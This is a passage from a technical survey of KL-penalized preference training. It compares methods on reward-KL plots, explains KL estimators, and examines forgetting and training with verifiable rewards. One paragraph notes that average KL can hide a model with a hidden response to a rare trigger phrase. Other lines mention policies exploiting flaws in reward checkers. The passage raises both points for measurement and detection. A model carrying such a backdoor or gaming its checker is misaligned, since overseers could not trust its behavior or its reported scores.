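Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. On the eight-billion-parameter model, the listed settings give 24 to 36 combinations for each pointwise method and 7 to 24 for each pairwise one. More attempts tend to produce a higher best score, so the search favored the pointwise methods, which still scored lower. Every pairwise method also stays ahead when each method's three best settings are averaged.

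The evidence for a shift at equal KL is less clear than the difference in best scores. In the KL plot for the eight-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods reach higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlap. However, the sweep over β was wide, so if all eight methods shared one curve, each should come close to the curve's peak at some β. The pointwise methods peak lower, which is hard to explain by movement along one curve. A shift between the two families is therefore likely at this size, but the results give little sign of one within the pairwise family.

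Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how the losses depend on average scores. Raising the scores of both responses to a prompt by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so a pointwise method uses some of the model's capacity to adjust average scores, which doesn't improve the ranking. They expect this to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and can't adjust the averages much on very hard ones. A small artificial experiment showed the same pattern.

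Tuning β made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Compared with fixing β at 1, choosing the best β raised the win rate on summaries by 43.4 percentage points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO. On AlpacaEval with the larger model, it raised ASFT's win rate by 8.3 points, more than the average gap between the families. Researchers who tune their own method but compare it with another method at a poor β could easily report a difference of that size.

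### Changing the penalty during training

Some newer methods adjust the KL penalty during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses a separate β for each pair of responses. It estimates how strongly the model would favor the preferred response if β were slightly lower or higher. If either change would separate the two responses more clearly, ε-DPO makes that change for the pair. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

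Lee and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogues with starting values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They plotted KL against the win rate over the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by PairRM, a model that compares two responses. The comparison included ordinary DPO and TR-DPO, which regularly moves the reference policy towards the current policy.

ε-DPO did better than both versions of TR-DPO at equal KL. Lee and colleagues claim only that its best win rate is higher than ordinary DPO's. DPO was tested at just four values of β, so its true peak may lie between two of them, and the higher win rate is weak evidence of a shift in the curve.

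The starting β also doesn't describe an ε-DPO run very well. Suppose each adjustment is about 1%, and at every step 60% of pairs lower β while 40% raise it. The average β then falls by about 0.2% per step, from 0.1 to 0.047 after 400 steps. DPO and ε-DPO runs that start at the same β can therefore end at quite different KLs.

In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, with Llama 3 8B, larger adjustments made both the KL and the win rate rise faster, which looks like movement along a curve. The final model scored 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. However, they took the DPO score from an earlier paper, so the comparison doesn't control for tuning effort or KL.

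TR-DPO's result was weak, but Ackermann and colleagues found gains from resetting the reference policy. They trained online and attribute the gains to the long training between resets. Moving the reference policy may not help without these conditions.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, also let the reference move. He and colleagues argue that PPO's KL penalty and clipping force the policy to stay close to both the original model π₀ and the current policy π_t, and that the region where this is possible shrinks as π_t moves away from π₀. They replace the two limits with one objective,

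E[A] − β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)],

where A is the reward minus its average for the prompt, and α is between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant, the bracket equals the KL from a single interpolated target, which is proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). Since π_t changes during training, the target follows the policy.

If every update reached its optimum, this would only move the policy along the ideal frontier, as with resets of the reference policy. Starting from π₀, the policy after t updates would be the ordinary tilted policy of π₀ with penalty coefficient

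αβ / [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ].

The effective KL penalty coefficient equals β after the first update and approaches αβ. With α = 0.5, the final penalty is half of β, so the policy would end further along the frontier than with ordinary PPO at the same β. Any shift of the frontier itself has to come from better optimization.

He and colleagues tested two versions of PPO with this double penalty on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Both gave more reward than standard PPO at the same KL, and the gap widened as KL increased. The better version reached a reward of 9.58, compared with 9.07 for PPO, and a language model judge preferred its responses to PPO's in 60% of comparisons.

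Whether the curves show a shift depends on which policy the KL is measured from. The caption calls the plot a "reward-KL Pareto frontier" but doesn't name that policy. If it is π₀, the plot is evidence of the same kind of shift as P3O's. If it is the interpolated target, the curves can't be compared, because the target moves with the new method's policy but not with PPO's.

The difference could be large. Suppose rewards under π₀ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, α is 0.5, and training converges 8 nats from π₀. The reward gain is 4, which is on the ideal frontier. But the final policy is only α² × 8 = 2 nats from the interpolated target. No policy 2 nats from π₀ can gain more than 2, so plotting the new policy at 2 nats would make its gain appear to be twice the maximum possible.

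The paper's final algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), optimizes the same objective without PPO. It fine-tunes the model on sampled responses, each weighted by (π₀/π_t)^α · exp(A/β). Its curves would also need KL from π₀ on the horizontal axis to show a shift.

### How gains fare against a well-tuned baseline

The table compares the evidence from each experiment.

| Comparison | What varied along the curve | Vertical axis | Result at equal KL | Evidence for a shift |
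|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO | Penalty or target KL, training time | True reward | DPO higher | Yes, over this PPO setup |
| P3O, PPO and online DPO | Training time | Proxy reward | P3O higher | Yes, for checkpoints during training |
| ABC and PPO | Training time | Training reward | ABC higher almost everywhere | Yes, over PPO without extensive tuning |
| KLQ and PPO | Penalty coefficient | Proxy reward | Nearly equal | None |
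| Eight offline losses | β, with the best learning rate | Judged win rate | Pairwise higher at 8B, with overlapping intervals | Likely between families at 8B, little within the pairwise family |
| ε-DPO and TR-DPO | Starting β | Judged win rate | ε-DPO higher | Some, from four settings |
| ε-DPO and DPO | Starting β | Judged win rate | Only a higher best score claimed | Weak |
| Double-penalty PPO and PPO | KL budget | Reward | Higher, if KL is from π₀ | Depends on the KL axis |

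These experiments can't show how often gains survive strong tuning in general, because only Gorbatovski and colleagues searched widely over settings for every method. In their tests of the eight-billion-parameter model, three of the seven alternatives scored about the same as DPO on AlpacaEval and four scored lower. Tang and colleagues also found similar curves across six offline losses. An offline method's reported advantage over DPO is therefore doubtful unless the settings for both methods were searched comparably.

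The online methods have not been tested as rigorously. P3O and ABC may be real improvements, but better settings might also raise PPO's curve. Testing PPO over the same range of learning rates, penalties and training lengths as P3O and ABC would show how much of their advantage remains.

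## Whether KL is a fair horizontal axis

Comparing two methods at equal KL assumes that a nat of KL is comparable between them. Gao and colleagues doubt this, although they put KL on the horizontal axis of their own gold curves. Researchers also calculate KL in several ways, and the choice can change which of two policies seems closer to the reference policy.

### KL as a common unit

The main argument for KL is that it can be measured for every method, whatever its tuning parameters. KL also depends only on a model's output probabilities, so two networks with different weights but the same output probabilities have the same KL. If a larger KL means more damage to abilities the reward doesn't measure, then two methods at equal KL put those abilities at similar risk.

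Gao and colleagues accept KL as a measure of optimization within a single method. They found smooth trends in KL across proxy sizes, and the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both of their policy sizes. But they warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize, because some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and a very small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a lot.

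Suppose a response has 30 places where the reference policy chooses between two equally good phrasings with equal probability. A model that always makes the same choice in each place has a KL of 30 × ln 2 = 20.8 nats, but its responses are no better or worse. If the reference policy answers a medical question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, a model that always answers "yes" has a KL of only 0.69 nats, and that change could matter far more to the person asking. The KLs of independent changes add up, so a policy that would be on the ideal frontier at 8 nats appears at 28.8 nats if it also fixes the 30 phrasing choices.

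Whether that is unfair depends on what the axis is for. As a measure of how hard a method has pushed on the reward, 28.8 nats is misleading. If the goal is to stay close to the reference policy, the extra 20.8 nats are a real drawback, and a method that avoids them is better. The training objective fits this second use, since it penalizes every nat equally. However, few people would mind losing some interchangeable phrasings, so this reply to Gao and colleagues works only if KL tracks the loss of something people do want to keep.

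### Gold reward against proxy reward

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods optimize directly. The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were far more alike on this plot than on the plot against KL. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Most of the difference on the KL plot therefore seems to come from how much KL each method needs to raise the proxy reward, not from how each one exploits the proxy's errors.

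A plot with proxy reward on the horizontal axis can't show whether a method uses more KL than necessary. It also can't be used to compare runs with different reward models unless someone puts the models' scores on a common scale, as Gao and colleagues did.

The choice of axis can change whether a method looks harmful. In Gao and colleagues' test of the KL penalty, runs with and without it had the same gold reward at the same KL, so a plot against KL shows no effect of the penalty on gold reward. But the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward at that KL. The penalty therefore looks harmful before the peak when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, because a penalized policy has less gold reward than an unpenalized one with the same proxy reward.

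### Totals and averages per token

The ideal frontier uses the total KL over the whole response, as does the sample code in Lambert's lecture, which adds up the tokens' log-ratios. Other researchers divide by the number of tokens. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral models under 48 settings, most of which led to a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, or 4 to 60 nats in total for a 200-token response. The helpfulness score collapsed above 0.3 nats per token, though this threshold may not apply to other models and tasks. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for continuations of about 24 tokens comes to about 0.42 nats per token.

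Total KL and KL per token can rank methods differently. Suppose method A writes 100-token responses at 0.10 nats per token, and method B writes 250-token responses at 0.06. B is closer to the reference policy per token, but its total is 15 nats and A's is 10. This matters because preference training often makes responses longer. The average per token can also fall when the total hasn't changed. If both A and the reference policy always added the same 100 tokens of boilerplate, A's total would stay at 10 nats while its average halved.

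Even "per token" is ambiguous. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and another has 190, each with a total log-ratio of 5. Dividing the combined log-ratio by the combined length gives 0.05 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' per-token values gives 0.26.

### Averages over prompts

The KL on a reward-KL plot is normally also averaged over prompts, which can hide extreme changes. If a model behaves exactly like the reference policy on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and has a KL of 50 nats on the last one, its average is 0.05 nats. A model with a hidden response to a rare trigger phrase could look like this. Reporting the largest values or a high percentile along with the average would make such a change easier to find, if the test prompts include the trigger.

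A reliable average needs many prompts, and extra responses to the same prompts are a poor substitute. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound on the sampling error in the penalized training objective. For n prompts with K responses each, the bound is proportional to

1/√n + 1/√(nK).

One response to each of 1,024 prompts gives a bound less than a third as large as 32 responses to each of 32 prompts, although both use 1,024 responses in total. The analysis also covers the common practice of clipping extreme log-ratios. If the limit is 10, a log-ratio of 30 is counted as 10, and collecting more samples doesn't remove this error.

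### The direction of KL

The usual plot shows KL(π ‖ π_ref). The other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the trained model has nearly stopped giving responses that used to be common. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, a model that always answers A has a KL of 0.69 nats in the usual direction and infinite KL in the other.

Best-of-n shows how much this can matter. Its density ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ gives

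KL(π_ref ‖ π) = n − 1 − log n,

if there are no ties and every single response is very improbable. For best-of-100, this is 94.4 nats, compared with 3.62 in the usual direction. With normally distributed rewards, a tilted policy that gains as much reward as best-of-100 has a KL of 3.14 nats in both directions. Best-of-100 is therefore close to ideal on the usual plot, but on a plot with the other direction it would need about 30 times as much KL as the tilted policy. It very rarely returns a response that the reward model scores poorly, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalizes this heavily.

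### Three estimators and a better one

Researchers have to estimate the KL from samples, commonly with one of three formulas. Let ℓ = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for a response y sampled from the trained model. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which training changes the probabilities of A and B from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1.

| Estimator | Formula | Value for A | Value for B | Average |
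|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | ℓ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k₂ | ½ℓ² | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k₃ | exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

The true KL is 0.368 nats. The average of k₁ is correct, but single values and small-sample averages can be negative. k₂ is never negative, but its average is wrong unless the two policies are close. k₃ is never negative and its average is correct here. However, because k₃ contains an exponential, a response that is a million times as probable under the reference policy as under the trained model adds about a million to the sum, so a few rare responses can dominate the estimate.

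Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested these estimators on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for k₁ and 2.54 for k₃, and k₃ averaged only 6.28. The errors of k₃ were worst for neutral and negative prompts, where the trained model occasionally wrote the kind of negative review the original model had favored.

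They also propose a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, named after a standard statistical technique for reducing variance. k₁ uses only the probability of the token that the model happened to sample. The new estimator uses the probabilities of every possible next token v at each position t, which the model computes anyway:

Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | y₍<ₜ₎) · log[π(v | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(v | y₍<ₜ₎)],

where y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before position t. The inner sum is the exact KL for the next token, so the estimate can't be negative. Its average is correct, and its variance is never larger than that of k₁. In the test, its standard deviation was 0.11, about what k₁ would achieve with twice as many responses.

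The same idea gives a less noisy gradient for the KL penalty during training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each version of the gradient, using values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and plotted reward against KL for all 36 together. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model beats on both reward and KL. The Rao-Blackwellized runs made up 76% of the front, and 95% of the part below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant in a permutation test. This is evidence of a real shift, since the researchers measured KL the same way for both groups. But the percentages don't measure the size of the improvement, and the experiment covers only one small model on one task.

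### Estimators as training losses

An estimator that is good for reporting KL can be useless for controlling it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. Training code samples responses, treats them as fixed, and differentiates a loss with respect to the model's parameters. If the loss is k₁, the reference policy's term disappears from the gradient because it doesn't depend on those parameters. The remaining term, ∇ log π, averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. The penalty therefore adds noise to training but doesn't pull the model toward the reference policy.

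A correct penalty multiplies ∇ log π by ℓ for each response. PPO does this by subtracting β·k₁ from the reward. Although k₂ is a biased estimate of KL, Liu and colleagues prove that using it as the loss has the same effect on the gradient if the responses come from the current model.

GRPO uses k₃ as its loss, which replaces the multiplier ℓ with 1 − exp(−ℓ). The two are nearly equal when ℓ is small. But if a response has become 100 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the correct multiplier is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99, and if it has become 100 times less probable, they are −4.6 and −99. Averaged over fresh samples of whole responses, GRPO's version is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), while the usual plot shows KL(π ‖ π_ref). GRPO's β therefore doesn't equal the slope of the ideal frontier, even after perfect training.

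A paper should therefore state which KL formula it used for the penalty and which for the horizontal axis. The KL values in a training log may come from the penalty's formula, and the two formulas can give very different values, as with the k₂ estimates of Coste and colleagues.

### Identical actions with different KLs

Two policies can even behave identically and have different KLs. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) compared two rules for adapting a simulated robot's frozen policy to new goals. Each rule combines the frozen policy with a second policy that reflects the new goal, and produces a normal distribution over actions. With matching settings, the two distributions have the same mean, but one has 1 + β times the variance of the other. The robot always takes the mean action, so the variance doesn't affect its behavior. At β = 1, the two rules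 gave exactly the same returns and episode lengths in all 12 combinations of environment and goal.

The KL still depends on the variance. Suppose the frozen policy has a mean of 0, the second policy has a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. At β = 1, both rules choose an action of 1, but their KLs from the frozen policy are 0.50 and 0.60 nats. Hossain and colleagues write that the reported KLs differ by the same fixed factor as the variances, which would be 2 in this example. That doesn't follow, because KL also depends on the shift in the mean, which is the same for both rules. Earlier drafts ranked the rules by return gained per unit of KL, and Hossain and colleagues were still right to drop this measure on the grounds that the difference was "purely a convention".

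Language models have the same problem when they always output the most probable token. One model may give that token a probability of 60% and another 99%. They write the same text, but their KLs differ when calculated from the full probabilities. A fair plot would show reward and KL that are both calculated from the distribution the model samples from. It would also show which policy KL is measured from, which DAR's reward-KL plot doesn't do.

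### Whether KL predicts forgetting

Wasted KL is harmful if it makes a model forget. Shenfeld and colleagues present the best evidence that it does. They took a small image classifier that had learned to recognize digits and clothing, trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different policies could achieve perfect accuracy.

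When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL, supervised training and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. They then calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they deliberately lowered the KL and forgetting fell too.

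KL(π ‖ π_ref), the direction on the usual plot, predicted forgetting nearly as well as KL(π_ref ‖ π), with an R² of 0.93 compared with 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an R² of at most 0.58. The relation between KL and forgetting was weaker for language models. Lambert's textbook cites the 0.96, which comes from the image classifier.

Later results are mixed. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and tested them on others. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 percentage points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 on the others. GRPO gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

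That doesn't rule out KL as a predictor of forgetting, because online training may stay close to the starting model without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no penalty either. But Chen and colleagues also found that the relation between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* later reported similar exceptions, though from only a few models.

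*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that score well. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on an old task fell as KL rose. Under GRPO, it stayed stable over a wider range of KLs and showed no association with KL. This is a problem for comparing methods at equal KL, because the same KL could mean serious forgetting for one method and hardly any for the other.

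*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) suggests one reason, using a simple model of a policy with one old behavior and one new one. Training can eliminate the old behavior even when the policy could represent both. If the starting policy used each behavior half the time, eliminating the old one takes a KL of only 0.69 nats in the usual direction. Changes in phrasing habits could add up to 20.8 nats without the policy forgetting anything important.

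Limiting KL can still reduce forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning left a 14-billion-parameter model worse than an untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, greatly reduced the forgetting and slightly improved learning of the new task. Raising the coefficient to 0.01 and also training on text similar to the model's original data almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned the new task slightly less well.

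KL thus seems useful for limiting forgetting within one training setup, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that a given KL always corresponds to the same loss of ability. *GFT* (2026), which introduces a fine-tuning method of that name, uses average KL as a proxy for forgetting. It also reports scores on other benchmarks, which are necessary because KL alone doesn't measure how much ability the model lost.

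### Other horizontal axes

Researchers who care mainly about lost abilities can plot them directly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of language models with different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on older benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. Chen and colleagues reported each method's gain on the target task and its average loss on other tasks. These measures are easier to interpret than nats, but they show damage only to the abilities tested. KL captures any change in the model's responses to the prompts used, including changes that no benchmark covers.

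Another possible axis is diversity, which KL captures only in part. The definition of KL splits into two terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −E_π[log π_ref(y)] − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, a measure of how varied its responses are. The first term is large when the reference policy finds those responses unlikely. A model can reach 3 nats by keeping only one in 20 of the reference policy's equally likely responses, or by writing equally varied responses that the reference policy finds much less likely. The first model has become repetitive and the second unfamiliar, but they have the same KL. Reporting entropy next to KL would distinguish them.

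Ranking methods by compute instead of KL can reverse their order, as in the earlier comparison of best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat. A company that pays for every response may care more about the number of draws than the number of nats. A trained policy, by contrast, takes a lot of compute to train but then needs only one draw per response. A fair comparison by compute therefore also depends on how many responses the model will write.

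## Training on checkable answers with little or no KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program might compare a number with the known solution to a math problem or run unit tests on code. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The rest of the training loop stays the same, and GRPO or a similar algorithm makes the passing responses more probable. Many recent recipes set β to zero, so nothing in the objective limits the KL from the reference policy.

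### Why recipes drop the penalty

Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. A wrong answer is still marked wrong however far the policy moves, so there is less need for a KL penalty. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because it removes the need to run the reference policy on every response.

Checkers sometimes pass wrong answers or fail right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in an idealized model of GRPO, training still improves accuracy as long as the checker is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with no KL penalty (β = 0) and flipped some of the test results at random. With unaltered results, accuracy on new problems rose from about 13% to 20.8%. It rose to 18.6% when the checker passed 90% of right programs and 20% of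 wrong ones, but fell to 0.16% when it passed 50% of right programs and 60% of wrong ones. Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones, because if a test suite always misses the same bug, the policy can learn to exploit it, and the reward is again an imperfect proxy.

Most of the 2026 recipes in Lambert's lecture have no KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3's recipe has no reference policy at all. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and coauthors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. Their main source of instability was the difference between the model being trained and the slightly different version that had generated the responses. This instability did not occur in tasks with fewer than five turns, and it grew in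 tasks with more than ten. Newer recipes therefore limit drift from the version that generated the responses, not from the original model.

Lambert's example of a run without a KL penalty is the million-episode GRPO run mentioned earlier, which trained the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model straight after pretraining. Its reward climbed while its KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. So removing the penalty doesn't always make KL grow uncontrollably. But the two curves don't show how much of the KL was necessary for the reward.

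### Useful and surplus KL

For a pass/fail reward, we can calculate the necessary part. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The filtered policy, π_filt, is the reference policy conditioned on being right, so it gives each right response a probability of π_ref(y)/p. Now take any policy q that is always right. For every response it gives, π_ref(y) = p·π_filt(y), and therefore

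KL(q ‖ π_ref) = E_q[log(q(y) / (p·π_filt(y)))] = log(1/p) + KL(q ‖ π_filt).

The first term is the least KL needed for perfect accuracy, which is where the pass/fail frontier ends. The second term is surplus KL, because it adds no reward.

With p = 0.2, the useful part is 1.61 nats. Suppose there are ten right responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.02. A trained model that spreads its probability evenly over some of them always gets a reward of 1, but its KL depends on how many it keeps.

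| Right responses kept | Total KL (nats) | Surplus KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 3.91 | 2.30 |

In this example, the surplus equals the entropy the model has lost relative to the filtered policy. In general, surplus KL measures any change in the mix of right responses, and some changes increase variety. If one solution makes up 91% of the filtered policy's responses and nine others make up 1% each, a model that uses all ten equally has a surplus of 1.85 nats. Surplus KL also includes harmless changes of phrasing, so a large value is a reason to look for lost variety but doesn't prove that any was lost.

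If the trained model is right only a fraction s of the time, the useful part is

s·log(s/p) + (1 − s)·log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)].

For p = 0.2 and s = 0.9, this is 1.15 nats, so a model at 5 nats would have a surplus of 3.85. Part of that surplus may come from changes in the mix of wrong responses. With many prompts, the useful part has to be calculated for each one and then averaged. For example, two prompts with p = 0.02 and p = 0.38 have an average p of 0.2, but perfect accuracy on both requires an average of 2.44 nats, rather than the 1.61 nats calculated from the average p.

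### Where a vanishing penalty leads

Dymetman proves that the optimum of the penalized objective approaches the filtered policy as β goes to zero. Tilting multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor, so right responses keep their relative proportions while wrong ones become less likely. With p = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy is wrong 0.02% of the time. Always-right policies all earn the same reward, but with any positive β, the filtered one scores highest among them on the penalized objective.

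Real training may end far from the filtered policy, partly because the network can't always represent it. Dymetman illustrates this with a policy that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a response is right if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are right, and the reference policy succeeds about 35% of the time. The trained policy can choose the third token based only on the second, so it can't reliably match the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 combined. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

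The policy's limited form explains only part of this collapse. A policy of this form that is always right can use at most three different responses, so perfect accuracy requires giving up the other six. But spreading probability over three right responses, in their original proportions, gives a lower KL divergence than always giving one of them. Using three therefore scores better on the penalized objective, so the final collapse to 000 must be a failure of optimization. Dymetman found a similar failure when the policy could represent the filtered policy exactly. Gradient ascent with a small β still collapsed, though much less when it started from the solution for a moderate β.

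The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests how such a collapse can happen in GRPO. They group right responses into types of solution and let yᵢ be type i's share of the right responses. Without a KL penalty, that share changes in proportion to

yᵢ·(yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²).

If three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 0.38. Only the most common type has a share above 0.38, so it grows and the other two shrink, although all three earn the same reward. Eventually it takes over. Rad and colleagues' coding experiments measured accuracy, not variety, so they didn't test this prediction.

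### The price of a higher one-try success rate

Lost variety harms a model on prompts where it no longer uses the approaches that would have worked, but not on prompts it always answers correctly. Researchers look for this harm with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent tries is right. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR raises pass@1, but that the starting model overtakes the trained one when k is large.

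*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) derives this reversal from a simple model. A policy picks strategy j with probability wⱼ, whatever the prompt, and the strategy solves prompt x with a fixed probability q_xj. The success rate on prompt x is the sum of wⱼ·q_xj over all strategies. Idealized training multiplies each wⱼ by exp(t·q̄ⱼ), where q̄ⱼ is the strategy's average success rate and t measures training time, so the strategies with the highest average success rates gradually replace the rest.

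The main theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can. Any update that raises pass@1 must then lower the success rate on at least one prompt, because probability added to one strategy comes from another. The result can fail if each strategy is only the best on some prompts. For example, a third strategy might do nearly as well as each of two specialists on that specialist's own prompts and much better than it on others. Shifting probability from both specialists to the third strategy can then raise the success rate on some prompts without lowering it on any.

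Lower success on one prompt after training isn't enough to give the starting model the higher pass@k at large k. Liu adds a second condition, that the prompts with the lowest starting success rate are solved only by strategies with below-average success. Training then lowers success on the hardest prompts even further, and these prompts determine pass@k when k is large.

The best possible trade-off comes from maximizing pass@1 while every prompt keeps at least a fraction γ of its starting success rate. Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the prompts, strategy B always solves the other 20%, and neither solves any of the other's prompts. The starting policy uses B 40% of the time.

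| γ | Use of B | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting policy) | 40% | 56.0% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 77.6% | 83.0% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

At γ = 1, no prompt may get worse, and the whole gain in pass@1 disappears.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. Its strategies have fixed success rates, so training can't improve one or combine two. The policy also can't choose a strategy to suit the prompt, as a language model can. In the example, a policy that used B only on the prompts that needed it would reach 100% at every k. Liu also proves that no prompt gets worse under idealized training if each prompt has its own separate policy. Real models fall between these extremes, so the size of the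 loss has to be measured.

Liu looks for a trade-off between one-try and many-try success in Zhou's published results for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the trained model led the starting model by 14.9 percentage points at k = 1, 10.4 at k = 16 and 3.0 at k = 64, then trailed it by 0.8 points at k = 256. The lead clearly shrinks, but a reversal of 0.8 points at a single k is weak evidence that the curves cross. On the easier MATH500, the trained model stayed ahead up to k = 256. Zhou's version of GRPO designed to increase diversity did better than plain GRPO at every k on Omni-MATH. Liu's explanation is that plain GRPO was below the best possible trade-off, which leaves room to improve both one-try and many-try success.

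### Reading a flat reward curve

In RLVR, the policy may keep changing after the reward levels off. In the two-strategy example, reducing the use of B from 4% to zero raises pass@1 by only 2.4 points, which could look like saturation on a reward plot, but it lowers pass@16 by 9.6 points. Once the reward is at its maximum, any further increase in KL is surplus, so the plot of reward against KL becomes a horizontal line.

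A flat curve can also mean that the prompts no longer provide a training signal. GRPO compares the responses in a group, so a group that is all right or all wrong has no effect on the policy. The research institute Ai2 documents how its training code skips such groups. With eight responses per group, a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time gives an all-right group in 92% of cases, and a prompt it solves 1% of the time gives an all-wrong group just as often. A plateau may therefore occur because the prompts are too easy or too hard, and the model might still improve on others.

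### Room to explore against loss of variety

In theory, a weak penalty barely lowers accuracy on prompts that the reference policy solves fairly often, but it has a larger effect on very hard ones. If the reference policy solves a prompt once in 10,000 tries, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it only 69% of the time. The penalty can also slow the discovery of new solutions.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed this slowdown in a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Its success depended on a few critical tokens, where it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its starting level. When the researchers weakened the penalty wherever the original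 model was uncertain, the model learned considerably better. Their result supports a more selective penalty but, despite the paper's title, doesn't show that removing the penalty altogether would work as well.

*UpSkill* (2026), however, reports that a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 to 0.10 prevented entropy collapse in an arithmetic task and helped raise accuracy over several attempts. The benefit was larger for models that were stronger before reinforcement learning.

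*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the task. Using Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, it compared replay, which keeps training the model on correct solutions it found earlier, with KL penalties between 0.001 and 0.3. The table shows the results for replay and the strongest penalty on two of the tasks.

| Task | Method | Diversity score | pass@8 |
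|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

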